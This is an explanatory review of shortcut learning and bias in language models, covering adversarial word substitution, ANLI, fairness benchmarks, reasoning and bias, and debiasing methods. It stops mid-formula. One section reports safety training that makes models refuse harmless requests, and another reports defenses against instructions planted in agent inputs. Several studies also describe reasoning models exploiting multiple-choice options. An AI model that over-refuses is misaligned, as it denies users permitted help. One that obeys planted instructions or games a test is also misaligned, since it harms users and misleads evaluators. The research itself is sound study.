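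The failures suggest that the models relied on word overlap between the question and the passage. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The models also did better on short questions, where changing a word or two removes most of the overlap. Jia and Liang then replaced the sentence with ten words of gibberish. The four models' average score fell from about 76 to 6.7 when the adversary could use words from the question, and to 46.1 when it could use only common English words. Words from the question therefore account for much of the drop, though the models clearly had other weaknesses too.

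Jia and Liang then retrained one model on passages with added sentences. Its score on the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned new shallow heuristics, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the usual fake answers. Irrelevant additions can still mislead much stronger models. GPT-4 lost accuracy when Yuan and colleagues added an unrelated true statement to NLI hypotheses.

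### Replacing words

A model can also react to changes that should make no difference. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's confidence, then replaces those first. Each replacement must be the same part of speech and keep the sentence similar to the original, according to an automatic measure.

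The table shows BERT's accuracy on three tasks. As a control, the researchers replaced the same share of words at random positions.

| Task | Words replaced | Before | After TextFooler | After random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Topic of news articles | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| NLI (SNLI) | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

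The gap between the last two columns suggests that the predictions depended heavily on a few words. An older kind of network classified a review as negative when it described "contrived situations", but as positive after TextFooler changed that phrase to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The network may have learned to treat "contrived" as a sign of a bad review.

Many of the replacements were not really synonyms, however. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler turned this into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. Many people would also read the new version as negative.

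Jin and colleagues had asked people whether the altered sentences were similar to the originals, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. But similar sentences can differ in meaning, and when Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, the average rating was 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". They then tightened the limits on similarity and added a grammar check, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the cases it analyzed did not preserve the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common methods of choosing replacements often produce words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

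A defender of the attacks can reply that a altered sentence needs to keep only the same right answer, not the same meaning. When Jin and colleagues checked 100 SNLI examples aimed at BERT, people gave the original and altered sentences the same label 85% of the time. Even if every disagreement came from a changed answer, most of the successful attacks would still have exposed real errors. Some attacks also succeed under the stricter rules. For example, BERT changed its answer from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films".

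That is a failure, but it's hard to see what heuristic would explain it. The errors may come from quirks of one network rather than from a cue in the training data. Testing the same texts on other networks can help distinguish these causes, because networks trained on the same data should tend to fail together if a cue in that data caused the errors. On long film reviews, other networks correctly classified 75% to 90% of the texts that had fooled one network, so most of those failures were specific to that network. On SNLI the figure was 49% to 68%, so a shared cue could explain more of the failures there. Jia and Liang's sentences transferred between models far better. Those chosen to fool one of their four main models left the others with scores between 32 and 40, which makes it more convincing that all four had learned to rely on overlap.

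### People writing against a model

Human writers can look for weaknesses that no program has rules to test. For the NLI dataset ANLI, crowdworkers received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might fool a model. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When a hypothesis fooled the model, at least two other people checked the label.

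Over three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the hypotheses, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors. The researchers retrained the model on the new examples after each round. *Adversarial NLI* reports that confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of hypotheses in the first round, against BERT, to 8.1% in the second, against stronger RoBERTa networks. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

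A model's errors on ANLI can have several causes, so they don't isolate any one cue. In one example, a passage contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model answered "entailment", as a rule based on word overlap would. In another, the model did not recognize that someone who had "laid waste to" a journalist had killed him, which looks more like a gap in vocabulary. In a sample of the examples, 58% required outside facts or further reasoning, so many failures may not involve a heuristic. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labeled all three development sets by the kinds of inference involved, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, so researchers can see which kinds a model gets wrong most often.

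Examples written to fool one model may also exploit that model's quirks without being hard for others. In ANLI's second round, the RoBERTa models that writers tried to fool scored 19.3% on the test set. BERT, after training on the first round's examples, scored 32.6%, although it was less accurate than RoBERTa on MultiNLI. The test therefore exaggerated RoBERTa's weakness relative to BERT's. But BERT still did no better than chance (33%), and it should have answered most of the questions correctly if the writers had found only RoBERTa's quirks. ANLI also seems to offer fewer easy cues than MultiNLI, since the recent models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested lost much more of their advantage on ANLI when the nouns were removed.

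### Fairness under adversarial instructions

A model can pass an ordinary bias test because it has learned to recognize that kind of question and answer neutrally. *FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model still answers neutrally when the prompt pushes it to choose a side. It rewrites questions from three established bias tests as multiple-choice questions for which "not enough information" is the right answer. It then assigns the model a persona, adds instructions that conflict with a neutral answer, or rewords the question.

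The benchmark has 3,145 items. GPT-3.5 had answered each one neutrally on its own but failed at least three of five attempts at the adversarial version. The table shows how seven other models did.

| Model | Neutral answers, ordinary prompt | Neutral answers, adversarial prompt | Originally neutral answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% | 14.7% |
| Solar 10.7B | 76.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
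| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 36.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 29.2% | 8.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 10.9% | 52.7% |

The ordinary test sometimes ranked models wrongly. Llama 3 looked fairer than Mistral on it but did worse on adversarial prompts. The models were also vulnerable to different kinds of prompts. Conflicting instructions cut Llama 3's neutral answers from 73.4% to 19.5% but had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Reworded questions affected GPT-4o more, cutting its neutral answers from 79.3% to 65.4%.

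These scores show that neutrality can be fragile, but they are weaker evidence of hidden stereotypes. FLEX counts only the neutral answer as correct, so if an instruction made a model pick one of two people at random, the model would fail every question without favoring either group. Detecting a stereotype requires checking which group the model chooses, as Bai and colleagues did when they had models pair words with groups. The selection of adversarial prompts also makes the drops larger than random selection would, especially for models that share GPT-3.5's weaknesses.

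### Searching for realistic questions

A search for failures can be adversarial even if the resulting questions sound innocent. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions asking for help with matters such as education, money and relationships. Each question came in versions that differed only in the sex, race or religion of the user or someone close to the user. A target model answered each version three times, and a judge model compared the answers. The system kept the questions that produced the most bias, rewrote others and explored new topics.

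Its score for a question was

fitness = B · (6 − R)/5 · (6 − K)/5 · (1 − F/2)

B is the strength of the bias, R is how relevant the difference is to the question, and K is how openly the answer acknowledges the bias, each scored from 1 to 5. F is 1 if the difference comes from the model refusing to answer some versions of the question, and 0 otherwise. A strong bias (B = 4) with R = 2, K = 1 and F = 0 scores 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If the model fully acknowledges the bias (K = 5), the score falls to 0.64. Lowering the score in this way keeps the search from rewarding questions that only get a model to talk about prejudice.

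The researchers ran the search on six models and then removed unsuitable questions by hand. The remaining 407 questions form a benchmark called CAB, which they used to test nine other models. All nine had low average bias scores, between 1.41 and 1.95 on a scale where 1 means no bias. For questions about sex, GPT-5 had the lowest average (1.41) and Qwen3-235B the highest (1.95).

Individual answers could still differ a lot. When a co-founder asked for an email proposing a fair division of shares among three people, Grok 4 suggested 40% and final authority on key matters for a man, but an equal third for a woman. More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased answer from at least one of the nine models, but an 11% failure rate for each model would be enough to produce that figure if their failures were independent.

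The scores fell by about 40% when names replaced explicit mentions of the user's group, so some of the bias depended on stating the group outright, which many users would not do. The judge also counts differences in tone, not all of which harm the user. But the questions don't seem to exploit peculiarities of the models used in the search. Models from companies that had no models in the search, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, showed similar patterns. Claude 4 Sonnet, as a second judge, gave similar ratings for the questions about sex.

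### When safety training teaches a shortcut

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to rely on superficial cues. If words such as "exploit" appear mostly in harmful examples, the model can learn to refuse any request that contains them. It may also associate refusal with the formatting of the training prompts. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *DeShortcut-Align*, using three open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each model before safety training, after fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior, and after reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers.

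| Model | Needless refusals: before, fine-tuned, reinforced | Harmful requests handled safely: before, fine-tuned, reinforced | Points of safety lost when formatting changed: before, fine-tuned, reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.7%, 48.7%, 74.3% | 46.4%, 90.2%, 99.9% | 1.2, 12.8, 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.0%, 45.0%, 42.3% | 60.9%, 95.4%, 99.5% | −1.3, 7.6, 11.7 |
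| Qwen3-4B | 12.3%, 43.0%, 34.0% | 70.8%, 94.8%, 99.6% | 13.8, 15.8, 13.5 |

After the safety training, the models refused a third to three quarters of a set of sensitive but harmless requests, and they refused fewer harmful ones when the formatting changed. A developer who looked only at the middle column would miss both problems and think the training had worked almost perfectly. Qwen3-4B already depended on formatting before the training, so the training can't be the main cause of that dependence.

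During reinforcement learning, the model's reliance on formatting seemed to rise in the first 40 steps. It then declined while needless refusals kept increasing, which suggests that the model shifted to relying on trigger words. By about step 100, the model was getting nearly the full reward and had little left to learn from, much as a classifier stops learning from examples that already fit its cue.

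Liu and colleagues also expanded the fine-tuning data with harmless requests containing the suspected trigger words, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of needless refusals fell from 48.7% to 28.0%. Using harmless requests built around randomly chosen words instead lowered the rate to 35.3%. Trigger words probably matter, but much of the problem may have been too few harmless examples in the training data.

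Similar training can also damage *agents*, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. The text an agent reads may contain instructions planted by an attacker, so developers train agents to ignore them. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested several versions of this training on 97 tasks. Without it, Llama 3 8B took a valid first action in 96.9% of tasks. That rate fell to 22.7% after training with StruQ and 52.6% after training with SecAlign, both published defenses.

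Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcut learning. But the failures occurred before the agent had read any outside text, and most of StruQ's were malformed commands, so the model may have become worse at using tools. A separate test gives better evidence of a shortcut. It used 61 harmless technical texts with words such as "override", along with attacks that avoided obvious warning words. The original model accepted all the harmless texts, while the StruQ version refused 70.5% of them and the SecAlign version 24.6%. The original model caught 82.7% of the attacks, compared with 37.4% for the StruQ version and 26.7% for the SecAlign version.

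The damage varied greatly between defenses and models. Mistral 7B completed 50.5% of the agent tasks without defense training and 1.0% with SecAlign. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, completed 85.6%, almost as many as the undefended Llama 3 (86.6%), so defense training doesn't have to make an agent incompetent. Most of these results come from small models, but larger ones can have related faults. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained financial words.

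### How much does a successful attack prove?

A deliberate search can find failures that ordinary users would almost never encounter. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) examined possible word substitutions in individual film reviews. For 89.9% of the reviews, at least one combination of substitutions made BERT misclassify the review. Yet for about 91% of the reviews, a random combination had less than a 10% chance of doing so. Both can be true because the number of combinations is enormous. If a review has a million possible variants and 100 of them cause an error, a good search program may find one, but a random variant has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an error.

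Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT's answer stayed the same when they removed words such as "superb" but kept the opinion, partly because they did not choose their edits to fool the model. TextFooler searches for edits that will fool it, and on long film reviews it queried BERT more than 1,000 times per review on average.

Rare failures still matter when someone has a reason to look for them. A spammer needs only one version of a message that gets through. Rare failures also matter in large services, since a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 would occur 1,000 times a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day. But a model that resists attacks is not necessarily reliable on new kinds of text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) pointed out that researchers had barely studied whether one kind of robustness carries over to the other.

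A fair adversarial test needs independent people to confirm the right answer to each altered text. Without this check, the models' error rate in ANLI would have looked twice as high. To identify the cue a model relies on, the test also needs a control that alters the text just as much but leaves out the cue, such as Jia and Liang's gibberish without question words. Testing models that were not used to find the inputs shows whether they share the weakness. FLEX and CAB both include such tests, but all of FLEX's items come from the failures of one model, GPT-3.5. CAB's questions come from searches on six models, so they are less likely to reflect the peculiarities of any one model.

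Researchers should also report how many attempts the adversary made and how often random changes cause the same failure. People need to face the same number of attempts as the model, because fewer attempts would expose fewer of their ordinary slips and make the model look worse by comparison. Comparisons between attacks need equal rules too. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an earlier program, GeneticAttack, but TextFooler also allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues held both programs to the same limits, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

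## Does step-by-step reasoning remove heuristics and biases?

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, made up of words or pieces of words called *reasoning tokens*, before it answers. This should make the model depend less on its first association, because each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next, and the answer can draw on what it has worked out. Psychologists explain many human errors in a similar way, saying that a fast judgment supplies an answer and slower deliberation sometimes corrects it. But the model's associations also shape the steps it writes, so it can reason from a stereotype as easily as from a fact.

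Earlier results are mixed. Step-by-step prompting helped GPT-4 on one kind of misleading HANS sentence and hurt it on another. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, still did better than chance on MultiNLI with the nouns removed.

### Word associations with and without reasoning

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) uses Bai and colleagues' word association test, in which a model pairs each word on a list with one of two groups. Apsel and Jones chose fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias. They ran each test on each model 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no stereotyped pattern.

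| Family | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning | How the researchers added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 | Used o3 instead of GPT-4.1 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 | Changed a setting in Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 | Changed a setting in Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 | Asked Llama 3.3 70B to think step by step |

The GPT and Claude scores fell by more than two thirds, while the changes for Gemini and Llama could be due to chance. The GPT comparison is weak evidence because o3 and GPT-4.1 are different models that may differ in relevant ways besides reasoning. The Llama comparison tests a prompt, which may not have the same effect as training a model to reason. The Claude and Gemini comparisons avoid both problems because the same model answered with and without reasoning, but their results differ.

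Apsel and Jones then checked whether reasoning weakens associations in general. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral words, but writers mostly use "cause" with bad things, such as damage, and "restore" with good ones, such as peace. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair "restore" and similar words with pleasant words. Reasoning did not significantly change this in any of the four model families, though the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly.

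Post-training may explain the difference. Developers train models to treat stereotypes about people as wrong, and reasoning may let a model apply that training. They have no reason to train a model to treat "cause" as neutral. The results for individual stereotypes fit this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, followed by the one between gender and careers. It had almost no effect on associations involving skin tone or weight. Words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so a model may not recognize these stereotypes and therefore may not correct them.

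This evidence is indirect. The comparison with neutral words uses only one set of eight words, and the study did not test any model before and after post-training. A low score doesn't prove that an association is weak, because a model that recognizes the test can spread the two groups evenly over the list, score near 0, and still give Ben the management workshop. Apsel and Jones accept that reasoning models may only have become better at this task.

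### What extra reasoning tokens measure

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much models reasoned, not what they answered. The human version of the association test measures response time, so they counted reasoning tokens instead. They gave a model a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and then asked it to categorize one name. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the request.

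In most of the tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. For o3-mini, the average increase was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern for young and old people, but in the tests on race and gender it used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype.

Lee and Lai interpret the extra tokens as effort, but some may come from safety checks. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. By contrast, o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. The main comparison leaves out refusals, which tend to be long, but it still counts any tokens a model spends considering a refusal before complying.

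The task's relevance to bias came up in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models. Its reasoning also often identified the test by its abbreviation, "IAT", 1,231 times when the rule went against the association and only 441 times when it matched. If recognizing the test made the reasoning longer, Claude should have used more tokens when the rule went against the association, but on race and gender it used fewer. Lee and Lai conclude that the content of the reasoning does not readily explain the differences.

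Safety checks can't explain the whole pattern in the other models either. All five models used more tokens when they had to link insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, which no safety policy forbids. An odd rule may simply take more checking, as it might for a person.

Studying ordinary reasoning problems, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a guess as soon as it processes a question, and reasons for longer when later steps conflict with that guess. To find the guess, they had models answer without reasoning. In a Chinese character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 was right 55.8% of the time when it answered directly and 99.2% of the time after reasoning. Its reasoning was 32% longer in the half of the cases where the first guess deviated more. Across the models and tasks they tested, the increase ranged from 21% to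 42%.

Two interventions support the claim that the guess causes the extra reasoning. Removing the question partway through reduced the number of redundant steps, and planting a guess changed the amount of overthinking accordingly. Several methods designed to prevent overthinking did not remove the guess's influence.

If the same thing happened in Lee and Lai's tests, the extra tokens show that a model had to overcome an association, but not that the association would otherwise have determined its answer. The test could not reveal a biased decision anyway, because the rule dictated the answer. Token counts also change with details that involve no stereotype. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine learning study design and one with a flaw. Several models reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original came second, even on items they got right in both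 orders.

### Puzzles in which a stereotype misleads

A word association test has no right answer, so it can't show whether reasoning corrects a mistake. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2026) introduced PRIME, a test made of logic puzzles that have right answers. In each puzzle, the model uses clues to work out which person has which job, food, house color and so on. The clues alone determine the solution.

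Each puzzle has three versions with the same logical structure. The solution fits gender stereotypes in the first (Alice is a nurse and Ben a doctor) and contradicts them in the second, while the third replaces the names with labels such as "Person A". All five models tested made more mistakes when the solution contradicted the stereotype. The table shows the average number of swaps needed to correct the stereotype-related column in Llama 3.1 70B's solutions when it answered directly and when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

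| People and categories | Solution fits the stereotype | Solution contradicts it | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.27, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.23 | 0.17, 0.03 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.37 | 0.23, 0.09 |
| 4 and 3 | 1.24, 1.06 | 1.47, 1.21 | 0.23, 0.15 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.34, 1.32 | 1.66, 1.49 | 0.32, 0.17 |

In a puzzle with two people, a column needs at most one swap, so the first two rows are also error rates. In the smallest puzzles, Llama got 44% of the counter-stereotypical columns wrong when it answered directly, not much better than guessing, and 23% when it reasoned step by step.

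Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap by an average of 56% across the four puzzle sizes. The reduction was 82% for the smallest puzzles but only 35% and 47% for the two sizes with four people. Longer deductions leave more room for error, and a model that loses track of the deduction may fall back on the stereotype. A model that solved every puzzle would have no gap, so part of the benefit may come simply from better logic. An instruction to avoid bias, without step-by-step reasoning, did not shrink the gap at any size.

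The same kind of prompt had no effect on a slightly newer Llama in Apsel and Jones' association test. The models and prompts were not identical, but a difference between the tasks could explain the contrast. In a puzzle, the model can use a clue at each step, whereas it has no clue to whether "Ben" or "Julia" is the right name to write next to the word "salary".

### Is longer reasoning better?

If deliberation corrects first impressions, more of it should correct them further. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on six decision biases known from psychology. One is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself. Each of 30 management scenarios came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision. Seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, chose an answer from a numbered scale, ten times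 per version. The score was

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the misleading detail, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people typically show. On an 11-point scale, a two-point shift in that direction gives a score of 0.2.

Kraishan compared reasoning models with matched models that answered directly and found that the shifts were 0.031 larger with reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The lower end of that interval would be a reduction of 0.010, which is small compared with GPT-5.1's average shift of 0.243 without reasoning and 0.299 with it. All seven models showed anchoring, but framing a choice as a gain or a loss moved the models in the opposite direction from people. A test that looked only for human-like errors would have missed this framing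 effect.

The study also shows that experiments with "thinking budgets" can mislead, because models may use far fewer tokens than the limit or exceed it. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens on average, whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Claude's use rose with the limit, but only to an average of 620 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used and found that bias did not reliably decrease with more tokens in any model. This doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

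Other studies compare long and short reasoning on the same questions, with conflicting results. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that longer reasoning was weakly associated with wrong answers on three bias benchmarks. The correlations between length and correctness ranged from −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounted for at most about 5% of the variation. The content of the reasoning may matter more. In *BiasTrace* (2026), the odds of a biased output from Qwen3 models were about 2.5 times as high when the reasoning showed signs of overthinking, even after controlling for length.

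*Value Leakage* (2026) found the opposite relationship in most models outside the Qwen family. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions. However, the models reasoned for longer, and made more estimates, when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. If a model stops as soon as it gets an estimate that suits its values and otherwise tries again, its short attempts will all end in answers that suit its values, while its long ones will have mixed results. Longer reasoning will then look less biased, even though deciding whether to keep going skews the answers. The paper therefore warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

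### The position of an answer

Reasoning should also make a model ignore the position of an option in a list, and it seems to help when the model has to find a fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions from several documents, and the performance of reasoning models depended less on where the relevant document was placed.

Reasoning can strengthen a bias when the choice is a matter of preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between options. The estimated preference for the option in one position grew in three of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.172 to 2.628. In Qwen3 8B it changed direction, from 0.305 to −1.141. Reasoning also generally made the choices less random, which may account for part of the increase.

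*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar division within one experiment, where reasoning models that judged pairs of answers tended to favor the last one, but much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. The paper suggests that the models treat earlier text as preparation and later text as the conclusion. Inserting the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the options affected the judgments of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialized reasoning model, behaved similarly, so the cause may be the training data more than the reasoning.

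Reasoning can also help a model exploit cues in the answer options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Reasoning models were especially good at using the options, for instance by working backward from them or eliminating unlikely ones. A high multiple-choice score may therefore overstate how well such a model would answer the same questions without options.

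### When reasoning increases bias

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) compared language models' decisions with and without reasoning. Three open models with about 32 billion parameters predicted from short profiles whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime or would default on a credit card. Each profile had a counterfactual copy that differed only in the person's sex or race.

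Without reasoning, the two versions received different answers in 688 of 41,404 pairs (1.7%). With reasoning, this happened in 3,576 pairs (8.6%). Reasoning resolved 620 of the original disagreements but created 3,508 new ones, and new disagreements outnumbered resolved ones for every model and every task.

That imbalance alone doesn't show that the models reasoned from stereotypes. Suppose 980 of 1,000 pairs agree at first, and reasoning then changes each answer at random with 5% probability. A pair switches between agreement and disagreement if exactly one of its two answers changes, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Even without any bias, reasoning would create about 93 disagreements and resolve about two. Pan and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that the imbalance follows from the small number of disagreements at the start.

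The new disagreements were split fairly evenly between the two directions. In 1,638 of them, only the version about a man or a White person received a "yes", and in 1,870 only the version about a woman or a non-White person did. Most of the increase could therefore come from reasoning that changes with any small change in wording. Pairs that differ in a word unrelated to any group would help to test this. But some results were clearly lopsided. When QwQ-32B predicted reoffending, reasoning added 269 disagreements in which only the non-White defendant received a "yes" and 82 in which only the White defendant did.

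Disagreements like these can largely cancel out in group averages, as they did in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. Reasoning increased the average difference between groups in four of the nine model-task combinations, decreased it in four and left it about the same in one. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one compared group averages and the other compared pairs.

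Older studies that found an increase in bias mostly measured something else. Pan and colleagues cite work by Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in which step-by-step prompting produced more harmful and stereotyped answers to sensitive questions. They also cite two studies from 2025. Xuyang Wu and colleagues found more bias in reasoning models on questions about stereotypes, while Kabra and colleagues found less. Written reasoning can also hide the bias in a model's decisions, as in Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests.

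### What decides whether reasoning helps

Reasoning helps most when the task contains facts that determine the answer and the model can work through them to reach it. Apsel and Jones cite another example, in which models had to count the feminine words in a list that also contained words merely associated with women. Step-by-step prompting made the models less likely to count the stereotyped words, because they could check each word against a definition. A résumé or credit history usually leaves several decisions defensible, and a model can find reasons for whichever one fits its associations.

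Without such facts, the effect of reasoning seems to depend largely on whether training has taught the model to treat the cue as irrelevant. This would explain why reasoning weakened the link between race and guilt in some models but had no reliable effect on anchoring. If this is right, reasoning should reduce bias more when a prompt names a person's race than when only the person's dialect suggests it, since dialect prejudice is harder to recognize. An experiment could test this by giving one model both kinds of prompt, with reasoning on and off.

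## Which repairs work, and do they hold in new domains?

Step-by-step reasoning changes how a model arrives at an answer but leaves its learned associations in place. Developers can try to remove a shallow heuristic or social bias by changing the training data, the training objective or the model's internal representations, or they can leave the model as it is and change how they use it. Most of these repairs require knowing something in advance, such as which cue causes the problem or which training examples contradict it. A repair that works on one dataset may fail on another.

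### Changing the training data

*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds edited copies of the training examples in which only the cue differs. Suppose 90 of the 100 doctors in a dataset are men. Gender-swapped copies add 10 men and 90 women, so the enlarged dataset has 100 male and 100 female doctors, and gender no longer helps a model predict who is a doctor. *Rebalancing* drops some examples or gives others more weight to try to get the same result without new text.

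Both methods can work very well when the developer knows the cue and can edit it cleanly. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open language models to tell biographies of attorneys from biographies of paralegals. In the training data, 95% of the people in one job were men and 95% in the other were women. The test data reversed this. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. The models averaged 0.378, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while models fine-tuned on balanced data averaged 0.945.

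Gender in a biography is easy to edit because changing the names and pronouns doesn't change the person's job. In natural language inference (NLI), deleting "never" usually changes the correct label, so someone has to relabel the example. Balancing many cues at once is harder still. When Serrano and colleagues tried it by reweighting SNLI, the word pairs became more unbalanced.

### Minimizing the worst group's loss

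Developers can also keep the data and change the training objective. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

min over f of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and the sum runs over those examples. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and training could produce either of two models:

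| Model | Loss on the 90% group | Loss on the 10% group | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training picks A because its average loss is lower, and group DRO picks B. But B would have the lower average if the small group grew from 10% to 12% of the data, and at 50% the averages would be 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B. Group DRO prepares a model for any new mix of the same groups, but not for a domain that contains other groups, or for a harmful cue that the developer didn't use to define the groups.

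Group DRO can fail when a large network memorizes the training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to that point on MultiNLI, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.4%. When they stopped training early, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

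Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example. A program can find negation words in MultiNLI, but for toxic comments, people may have to mark every identity each comment mentions.

### Finding the exceptions automatically

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labeling the training groups by using a first model's mistakes. They train an ordinary model for a short time, so that it learns the easy cue but does not yet memorize the exceptions. They collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E, and train a second model that counts those examples λ times:

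λ Σ ℓ (examples in E) + Σ ℓ (all other examples)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples follow a cue, and the first model misclassifies 80 of the 100 exceptions and 20 of the other 900. With λ = 5, each misclassified example counts five times, so the exceptions count as 80 × 5 + 20 = 420 examples and the others as 20 × 5 + 880 = 980. This raises the exceptions' share of the training data from 10% to 30% without anyone identifying the cue. Mislabeled examples can also end up in the error set and count five times.

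Across two image tasks and two text tasks, this method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The worst-group gain was 75% of what group DRO achieved with full group labels. However, Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first training run using a small validation set with group labels, which they found essential.

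### Training against a biased model

A second family of methods trains a model alongside one that uses only the cue. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

p̂ ∝ p · b

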